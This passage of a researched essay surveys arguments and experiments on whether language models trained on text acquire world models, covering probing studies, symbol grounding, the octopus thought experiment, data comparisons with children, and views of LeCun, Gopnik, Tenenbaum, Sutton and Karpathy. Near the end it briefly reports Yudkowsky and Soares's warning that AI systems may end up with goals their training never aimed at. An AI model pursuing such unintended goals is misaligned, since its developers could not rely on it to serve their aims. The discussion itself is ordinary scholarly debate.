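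Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A smaller network then learned to predict these documents. A probe on this network picked the active direction 58 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. The probe's fit to the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate (R² = 0.49).

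A control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, so that there was no ring to learn, still scored 0.41. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the kind of text it was currently reading, and only a little from learning how the hidden direction moves. But the first network did learn something about the ring. Its activity for the eight directions fitted a circle better in the correct order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, which was not true of the control network.

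Training can also favour a simple model over an accurate one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built each token from five hidden processes running in parallel. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 242 dimensions of activity, while one that tracked each process separately would need 10. The trained network used about 11. The researchers then added noise that made beliefs about the processes depend on one another, so that separate tracking gave worse predictions. Networks still learned to track the processes separately first, and only slowly moved to a richer model. This bias probably helps when most things in the world are separate, such as a glass and a cat, but it can also make a network miss connections between them.

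A network can also contain a model of the world without using it. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a network on more than a million solutions to puzzles in which a program steers a robot around a grid, according to MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*. The network never saw the robot move. By the end, 92.4 per cent of the programs it wrote were correct, and a probe could read the robot's movements from the network's activity. The probe might have worked out the movements from the instructions itself, so the researchers trained another probe with the meanings reversed, with "up" meaning "down". It did worse, which suggests that the original meanings were in the network. But Rinard says that the experiments were not designed to show whether the network uses this internal simulation to solve the puzzles. The researchers who studied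 Othello-GPT answered the same question about their network with interventions.

Networks sometimes learn a general solution only late in training. Beckmann and Queloz describe this as grokking, in which a network only memorises its examples for a long time and then rather suddenly begins to get new ones right. They think that a single language model contains memorised fragments, shallow rules and more general mechanisms side by side. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly holds that neural networks often understand a domain in fragments that are locally reliable but rarely unified by a few principles. This mixed picture is more plausible than either pure word counting or a complete world model. Sutskever had also become more cautious by November 2025. In an interview that Patel (2025) published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age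 of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Meaning as relations between concepts

Suppose training does find the digit that flips with every push. The same digit would work equally well for a door that opens and shuts, so what makes it about a lamp? Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend an answer from the philosophy of mind called conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. On this view, the digit would be about a lamp because of its links to bulbs, darkness and reading in bed, which a digit for a door would lack.

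Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that exist only online. They would share no physical feature, but people would pay for all of them to have a letter delivered. Similarly, most of us understand that force equals mass times acceleration, though we could say very little about what mass ultimately is. Words like "justice" also mean something, although nobody can point at justice.

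Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Physicists can infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a network may be able to infer concepts from sentences in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to how much text can reveal. Their view implies that to settle whether a model has meanings, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because looking at its training data isn't enough.

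They do not claim that language models have human concepts in full. In their view, what a word refers to is one optional part of its role, and models that also learn from images match human judgements better. The theory fits concepts like stamps and justice better than the toddler's concept of a glass, which she knows partly by its weight in her hand. Infants also have expectations about hidden objects before they understand any words. So if the theory is right, a text-only model can mean something by "glass", but it may lack much of what the child means.

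### Do text models and image models agree?

If relations matter most, researchers can check whether a network trained only on text has learned the same relations as one trained only on pictures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, text and images are like two sets of shadows of the same things.

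They measured agreement with pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Take a photograph of a glass. The image network's activity places some other photographs nearest to it, and the language model's activity places some other captions nearest to the glass's caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n pairs:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{text}}(i) \cap N_{\text{image}}(i)|}{k}$$

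Here k is the length of each list. With 1,000 pairs and k = 10, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better also agree better with image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But agreement between language and image networks reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

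They also gave a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that a network learns to tell which things tend to occur near each other. Under their assumptions, the match between its vectors f for two things a and b is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where c is a constant. The fraction measures how much more often a occurs near b than it does in general. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, the fraction is the same for pictures as for descriptions, and both networks should learn the same pattern. But the red lamp breaks this condition, because texts that never mention colour describe a red lamp and a green one identically. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and ask how words could convey a total solar eclipse, or a picture the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". As their argument would predict,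 more detailed captions improved the agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement rise with network size by chance, partly because networks with more numbers per layer score higher even when their activity is unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a good one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the upward trend in agreement on the overall layout of the networks' activity largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

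The neighbour score of Huh and colleagues therefore still holds, but the larger claim of a shared model is in doubt. That claim is not refuted, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove a trend in the overall layout.

Even strong agreement between networks would not show what they agree on. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is already overwhelming, but researchers have no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that reality is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. Networks could also agree partly because they learn from the same human habits, since people choose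 what to photograph as well as what to write about. And two networks could both represent glasses as similar to cups even if neither can work out what happens when somebody pushes a glass off a table.

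## The case that words without senses are not enough

Networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures partly match in which things they treat as alike. Critics of text-only learning reply that this match doesn't show that a learner can connect words to objects. A learner may know that "glass" belongs near "cup" and "window" and still not know which objects in the kitchen are glasses.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

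The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic version of this argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each character the learner looks up leads only to more characters, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round.

He thought the task was difficult but possible for somebody who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they have a first language and know what people tend to write about. He thought it was impossible for somebody with no language at all, and he saw a "symbol system", a program that rearranges tokens by explicit rules based on their shapes, as being in this position.

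He argues that the rules of a symbol system depend only on the symbols' shapes, and that a definition only connects shapes to other shapes, so nothing inside the system determines what any symbol is about. Readers supply the meaning, as they do with the ink in a book. Human thoughts mean something without an outside reader, so he concludes that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

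Harnad proposed that a basic stock of words must connect to the senses through two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects make on the sense organs, and they let us tell one glass from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that separate glasses from other things, and they let us name a glass when we see one. A learner can then pick up other words from descriptions, without direct experience of the things they name. A child who can recognise glasses and stems can learn what a goblet is if somebody tells her that it is a glass with a stem. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad calls learning through the senses direct grounding and learning through descriptions indirect grounding. He left open the possibility that machines could have meanings. Infants start with the senses, and they have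 expectations about hidden objects months before they understand common words. A text-only model has only the indirect route, with no directly grounded words to build on.

Harnad aimed the argument at symbol systems and did not count neural networks among them. He wanted networks to learn the features that identify a glass. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he hoped to combine the two approaches, because symbols can form endless combinations but refer to nothing, while networks can link names to objects but, he thought, could not combine the names. Today's networks combine words fluently, so his view of that limit is out of date. But his networks would have received sensory input, and a language model receives text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still applies the argument to language models, reasoning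 that text, like symbols, is ungrounded.

I think this extension is fair as an argument about where a link to the world could come from. It is weaker as a claim about how much a network can learn, because a dictionary gives a few definitions per word, while a language model is trained on an enormous number of sentences written by people who live in the physical world.

### An octopus on the cable

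Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), directed the argument at language models. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which pairs expressions, E, with the communicative intents, I, that people use them to convey. An intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A text-only model gets the expressions and never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

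Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail at this point. They tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

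The story contains two separate claims. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and so has not learned what the word means. This follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. The second is a prediction that the octopus's ignorance would sooner or later show in its messages, and this has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and therefore rewrote the story so that the islanders might never notice the octopus.

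Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that the octopus might succeed with enough text. They answered that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system that lacks understanding in their sense could learn rules instead of memorising. For example, a network that predicts reports about a lamp can flip one digit at every push of the switch to track whether the lamp is on, and so handle sequences it has never seen. Bender and Koller give no reason why the octopus could not find similar rules for ropes and sticks. Researchers have to test whether real networks learn such rules.

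They also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from someone attending to the object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence against the idea that children acquire language just by hearing it. They give less support to the idea that a text-only model falls short because it lacks senses, since television supplies both sight and sound and the children still needed another person. They also don't show that a very different learner, with vastly more language, must have the same needs.

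Bender and Koller's claim applies only to models trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from tasks whose designers have labeled how pieces of text relate. So their argument does not cover the leading systems of 2026.

### What a perfect learner could get from text

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and then has to run one. They thought this impossible, because the programs alone don't show what running them produces. But programmers often write tests into their code, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and usually expect these tests to pass. A learner could work out what the equals sign does from many such lines. Ordinary sentences can provide similar evidence, since a sentence like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is more likely to appear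 when it is true.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far an ideal learner could get with such clues. Their learner may choose any two expressions, e and e′, and any surrounding text, κ, and ask whether the two have the same value there:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

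The program must settle on an internal representation of each expression after finitely many questions. It passes if a second program, which sees only the representations and the surrounding text, can always tell whether two expressions are equal.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can pass. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. "2+2" and "4" then get the same position, as does any other expression equal to four.

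The result changes when values depend on context. Suppose a language contains a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and only the learner does not know its value. The learner asks whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True" for n = 10, then 1,000, then a million, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,000,001. The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it forms the same representations, which are wrong for one of them. More questions do not solve this, because M could always be a finite number larger than any the learner has tried.

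This refutes the general claim that enough text always suffices. It is much weaker evidence about kitchens, and Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder. Their test also allows no mistakes in any context, however remote. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The difficulty isn't specific to text, because a learner who could run the programs and watch would still test only one n per run. The theorem is mostly about the limits of learning from finitely many cases, which children face too.

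### Does the link to the world have to run through the senses?

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that a problem exists, and they restate it for networks that compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. They complain that people use "grounding" for five different things, which the word "glass" can illustrate:

- Referential grounding connects the word to actual glasses.
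- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the learner's representations of how glasses look and feel.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "drink".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as an entry in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding gets a learner beyond connecting representations to one another. This goes against Harnad's solution, because connecting the word "glass" to a stored image of a glass just connects one representation to another, and we still have to explain what makes the image an image of a glass.

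In their reading, philosophers broadly agree that representation has two ingredients. The first is a causal connection that the system uses. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke represents fire only for a creature that relies on it to find out about fires. The second is a history of learning or selection that gives an internal state its job. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, its firing is a mistake. Without such a history nothing would count as a mistake, and a state that cannot be wrong does not represent anything.

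Neither ingredient involves eyes or hands. To illustrate this, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that millions of people have an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything they sense and do from birth. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings, just as a language model learns to predict the next token. The network would link "glass" to sights, sounds and hand movements, but it would have no more direct contact with a glass than a language model has, because both receive only data produced by people's lives. If this network can refer to glasses, a system can refer to things without having senses of its own.

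Harnad himself held that the link between a sensory representation and its object is purely causal. A causal chain also connects glasses to language models. A glass breaks, somebody sees it and writes about it, and training adjusts a network's weights to predict what she wrote. Text contains information about the world because people with senses wrote it. The chain passes through another person, but that doesn't seem like a reason to discount it.

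The requirement about history is harder to meet. Training rewards a network for matching the next word, even if the writer is lying or mistaken, so the function of its internal states may be to track texts, not glasses. This may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim particularly for models that developers have trained further on human ratings of their answers, since raters can mark an answer down for being false. That training comes after text prediction, so their best case does not apply to text prediction alone. They also don't claim that such models understand anything.

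They concede that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and they think a network trained on them would probably speak more convincingly. But they see this as a difference of degree. They think a text-only model could refer to glasses while knowing much less about them than a toddler does, just as a person can refer to a city she has only read about.

### How much has a four-year-old seen?

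Yann LeCun, who pioneered the networks behind much of modern image recognition, makes this case by comparing how much data children and language models take in. He has a commercial stake in the question, having left Meta to found AMI Labs, which had raised a reported $1 billion according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said, "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

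LeCun explained the child's side of the sum to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor whose firm has backed AMI Labs. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so two eyes deliver about two megabytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

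LeCun estimates that a language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, according to Yang Liang's 2026 report for the Chinese site DoNews. At his figure of three bytes per token, that is 6 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. LeCun infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The totals are rough. The Decoder reports a flow of 20 megabytes per second but gives the same total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, although that rate would produce ten times as much. An error of that size would matter little here, because the argument needs only a similar order of magnitude.

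A larger problem is that visual input is very repetitive. A toddler who looks at a glass on a table for one minute receives 120 megabytes, as much data as 40 million tokens of text, and learns little after the first few seconds. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* summarises LeCun's answer, which is that this redundancy makes learning possible. If each moment followed from the last in no regular way, there would be nothing to learn. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses visual input as padding, but it also means that we can't measure what a learner could learn by counting bytes, as the comparison does.

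If the totals are right, they rebut the common belief that children learn about the world from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. But they don't show that text is insufficient, because two datasets of equal size can have completely different contents. LeCun's conclusion also requires that text leaves out what matters most. He believes this, and told Gamble that much human knowledge "has nothing to do with language", but the arithmetic does not support that claim.

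The amount of visual data also seems a poor explanation of what children know. At eleven waking hours a day, a generous estimate for a baby, a child of four and a half months has received about a tenth of LeCun's total, yet infants of that age already pass the drawbridge test. Newly hatched chicks need only a few days with a single object. The blind toddler walked directly between objects in a room, and people blind from birth learn a good deal about colour.

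LeCun also argues that a model must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. Speaking at Brown University (2026), he used "world model" to mean a forward model, which makes such predictions. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of this, and he wants to train networks on video and other sensory data instead. His claim about language models is much easier to test than the claim about bytes, and it is too sweeping. A small network trained only on text about interacting automata learned to update its estimates about each of them at every step. It is not yet known how far this result extends to physical objects such as glasses and tables.

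### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank compared children and models only on how much language they receive, and the difference is enormous. He estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk.

| Learner | Words or tokens of language |
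|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6 million to 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | up to about 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion |
| Largest models, by LeCun's figures | 20 to 30 trillion |

Frank put the gap in language input between models and children at three to five orders of magnitude. With LeCun's newer figures, the largest models have had between 300,000 and 5 million times as much language as a five-year-old.

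The two comparisons together make byte counts look even worse as a measure of learning. At three bytes a word, everything a talkative family says to a child in five years comes to about 180 megabytes. Her eyes take in that much in a minute and a half, but nobody thinks she learns as much in that time as she does from five years of conversation.

Children may need so few words because their senses have already taught them what the words are about, but Frank lists this as only one of several possible explanations. Evolution may have given the brain something like Spelke's core knowledge. Children also hear simple language from people who respond to them, whereas a model reads text from everywhere and cannot interrupt. Part of the difference may also come from the tests, since psychologists usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help. These explanations could all be true, so the word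 gap shows that children have some other source of knowledge or a better way of learning, but not that the source is the senses.

The gap may also partly reflect the text models are trained on. Frank mentions TinyStories, a collection of simple stories on which very small networks became surprisingly competent. However, a larger language model wrote the stories, so the vast text it was trained on had already shaped them.

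### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he argued that a world model would let language models predict what will happen, but they can only predict "what a person would say". He said they mimic people, who do have models of the world.

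Patel replied that a network would surely have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens. He also asked whether predicting the next token and adjusting to the surprise wasn't exactly the kind of learning Sutton wanted. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what the model does.

Patel is right that the network adjusts to each surprise during pretraining, but as Sutton says, the surprise is always about which word comes next. How much this matters depends on how closely text matches events. Text is wrong or incomplete when writers lie, repeat a myth or leave out what everybody knows, and a text-only model cannot check it by, for example, knocking over a glass to see what happens.

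Sutton also complained that after training, a model "will not change" when a user's reply is unexpected. Patel pointed out that models do correct themselves while working through a problem, dropping a wrong approach and starting again. But those corrections last only while the model is processing that text. A toddler who has seen a glass shatter and then watches a plastic cup bounce will expect something different of the next cup, even a week later. A language model with fixed weights can use what it reads about the bouncing cup for the rest of the conversation, but it starts the next one without that information unless somebody stores the text or trains the model again.

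## The case that language models inherit a model made by others

Sutton criticized language models for mimicking people who have models of the world. Some psychologists and social scientists start from much the same observation but reach a milder conclusion. People have spent thousands of years working out how things behave and writing it down, so a network that learns to predict their writing picks up knowledge of the world. On this view, the knowledge is a compressed record of what other people found out, whereas a toddler builds her own model and tests it by dropping things.

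### Imitation and innovation

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how young children learn, is the best-known defender of this position. She calls language models a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people pass things on to one another.

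In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare language models with market prices. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want, and a shopper can act on it without knowing how the product was made. It also leaves a lot out, such as the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues think a language model is a similarly useful and incomplete summary of what people have written. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. They expect the summary to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training text and least accurate about rare or new ones, such as the glass on a tilting tray aboard a boat.

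They argue that people and other animals can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise those models as evidence comes in. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." For example, somebody had to find out that glass shatters before anybody could write it down.

Gopnik often makes the argument with folk tales. At a talk in Los Angeles that the John Templeton Foundation reported, she said that people imagine AI as a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the story of stone soup, in which travellers claim that they can make soup from stones, and the villagers gradually add carrots, onions and chicken. The soup ends up richer than any one villager could have made it, but the richness comes from the food. In her comparison, the stones are the learning algorithm, and the food is people's writing and ratings.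 *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) uses both stories and a third about a digital child.

She said at the talk that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, that adults are less good and that large models are "terrible". When asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the outside world by itself and changed its beliefs based on what it found.

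The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Gopnik on this in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). When he said GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test, Gopnik asked who knows more, Cowen or the Berkeley library. She said a legal code contains more law than any one lawyer knows, but nobody thinks of it as a lawyer. Cowen answered that he could make up an economics problem nobody had seen, and the AI would beat most economists at it. Gopnik asked whether it would reach a novel insight or only apply existing methods, and said she was sceptical.

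The library comparison works well for stored facts but badly for Cowen's new problem, because a library cannot solve a problem that none of its books contains. Gopnik had given a better explanation earlier in the conversation, when she said that models pick up patterns in how people set out their reasoning and reproduce them in new cases. Her scepticism about novel insights now looks less justified in mathematics, where AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But developers had also trained those systems by trial and error with rewards, so the proofs are weak evidence of what text prediction achieves by itself.

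Shalizi explains more technically how a summary can answer new questions. During training, a network learns which contexts to treat as similar, even if they look different, and makes similar predictions for them. Statisticians call this smoothing. A network that has never seen "the goblet slid off the altar" can treat it like the glass and the table and predict "shattered". Smoothing also determines which differences the network ignores, and if it ignores that the goblet is silver, the prediction will be wrong. Shalizi concludes that models provide "stored and accumulated intellect", not creative intelligence.

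Shalizi's own work with Crutchfield implies that the best way to group the lamp texts is by whether the lamp is on, so a network that smooths well enough is tracking the lamp. Calling a network a smoother therefore doesn't settle whether it has a model of the world.

### A teapot instead of a compass

Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the difference between imitation and innovation in a 2023 experiment, described in *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025). One question was how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass in people's minds and in text, but only the teapot works.

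When Yiu and colleagues asked which object went best with the usual tool, people scored 84.9 per cent and GPT-4 83.3. When they asked which object would do the job, adults scored 95.7 per cent, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9. The researchers concluded that learning from text "may not be sufficient to achieve tool innovation". Gjerde and colleagues point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, yet nobody concludes that children cannot innovate.

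They then wrote 20 new problems, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. In one, the solver had to sweep a floor without a broom, and the best of four options was a wig. The others included a bucket and laundry detergent, which people associate with cleaning. The 101 adults in the main condition scored 88.2 per cent. GPT-4o scored 86.0 per cent when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing, and the difference was not significant. With nine options, adults scored 79.1 per cent and GPT-4o, without that instruction, scored 71.0 per cent.

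The models' explanations for the swimming cap differed between generations. GPT-3.5's explanation for why a cap could not carry water was that such caps keep water out, while GPT-4o's answer noted that a cap turned upside down keeps water in. Both models did very badly on the question about cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, which 80 per cent of adults in the first experiment got right. Their explanation was that a ruler is not sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for anyone who has never handled such things to know that a thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber.

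That is one question out of twenty, so it is weak support for the idea that models fall short because they lack touch. The overall scores are better evidence against the idea that models can only repeat familiar associations, because the associated objects were always wrong answers. However, picking a wig from a list is easier than thinking of one, and GPT-4o had learned from images as well as text.

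### Good answers with and without a world model

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give relevant and mostly true answers across a wide range of tasks. They say that people also have "worldly knowledge", meaning that people use a world model to grasp what the answer is about.

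They explain instrumental knowledge as a result of the many tasks hidden in ordinary text. A summary usually follows "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) at the end of a long passage, so a network that infers that the task is to summarise will predict the next words better. A network could similarly learn to translate from how words and phrases correspond across languages, without using any knowledge of the things those words describe.

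To illustrate the difference, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it got the answer wrong eight times out of ten. Somebody who imagines the objects would give the same answer both times. A system that compares how plausible the phrases sound may do well with "ball" and "box" and worse with the rarer words. The test consists of two questions to a model from 2023, and Yildirim and Paul only suggest this explanation.

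Yildirim and Paul think the two kinds of knowledge are compatible. Like Sutskever, they think a network might recover some of the processes behind its training text by compressing it. But a detailed world model takes a lot of computation, so they expect training to produce only as much detail as helps with common tasks. For example, a rough simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but tracing its path requires a finer one. They therefore predict that language models will be accurate when a rough simulation is enough and get worse as more detail matters.

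### Adding language to a mind that already models the world

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks AI developers are wrong to start with language. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (*Daedalus*, 2026), he argues that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. In people, language comes later and greatly extends this ability.

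He sees the uneven abilities of language models as a sign that something is missing. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but got less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Such results show that these models don't develop abilities in the order children do, but not that a missing world model is the cause, and further training may close some of the gaps.

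Tenenbaum's alternative is to use the language model only as a translator. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table, such as several tall red stacks near the centre and a few short stacks at the edge. They judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped the table. The researchers had a language model turn each description into a program that generates possible arrangements of the blocks. They simulated the bump with a physics engine and averaged the results over several translations and simulations. These averages predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier version of the method that worked from pictures.

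Tenenbaum contrasts this with a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models trained on both text and images struggled to match people's judgements of whether a pictured stack of blocks was stable. The comparison is a little unfair, because scientists supplied a physics engine in the first case and the models in the second had none. Tenenbaum admits that human scientists wrote at least part of the world model in every domain where the first approach works well, but nobody writes a child's world model for her.

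His group is therefore trying to get the system to write its own small model for each situation. They tested a prototype on questions about team sports, such as how strong Sam is, given who beat whom in several canoe races. Other participants suggested new facts, such as that Avery had caught a stomach virus between rounds. A language model proposed how the virus might affect the race and translated this into code, which the system used to calculate probabilities. The system's judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

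In this design the language model supplies inherited knowledge, such as the fact that illness makes people weaker, and the program computes what follows from it. This division fits the middle position well. It also suggests that the language model had already learned a good deal about causes from text, since otherwise it could not have written a useful program about them.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

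If animals are born with brains ready to model the world, evolution must have prepared them, so pretraining may be better compared with evolution than with childhood. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that he sees pretraining as a crappy version of evolution. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already given it most of the ability. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can use internet text to give a network a starting point for further learning.

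According to *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, Karpathy published the essay "Animals vs Ghosts" on 1 October in reply to Patel's interview with Sutton. Sutton wants what Alan Turing called a "child machine", which learns by interacting with the world. In the text that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy agreed that animals never go through a stage of imitating a huge collection of web pages. He concluded that developers are "summoning ghosts", meaning imperfect copies of people distilled from their documents, and that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

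Sutskever was more doubtful about comparing pretraining to childhood or evolution when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He saw some similarities but also big differences. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but she knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but it can hardly explain why they also learn mathematics and programming reliably. Sutskever took this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning.

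The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2022 and 2023 that comparing pretraining to evolution confuses two levels. Evolution shaped how the brain learns and its reward system. A person's experience then changes the connections in her brain directly, much as training data change a network's weights. So Pope thinks pretraining corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the engineers' design of the network and training method corresponds to evolution.

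Pope's comparison seems to better describe how the changes happen, and Karpathy's the purpose of pretraining, which is to produce a starting point for later learning. The choice between them matters for forecasting how AI systems will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, often note that evolution selected people for having descendants, and people invented contraception. They expect that AI systems may likewise end up with goals their training never aimed at, and that their abilities may improve suddenly, as humans' did. If Pope is right, a system's values depend more directly on its data and rewards, which developers can choose. Karpathy's picture implies that ghosts have none of the curiosity and drives that evolution gave animals, according to a 2026 summary also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*. He admits that this may be "a little bit of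 philosophizing".

### Children inherit most of what they know too

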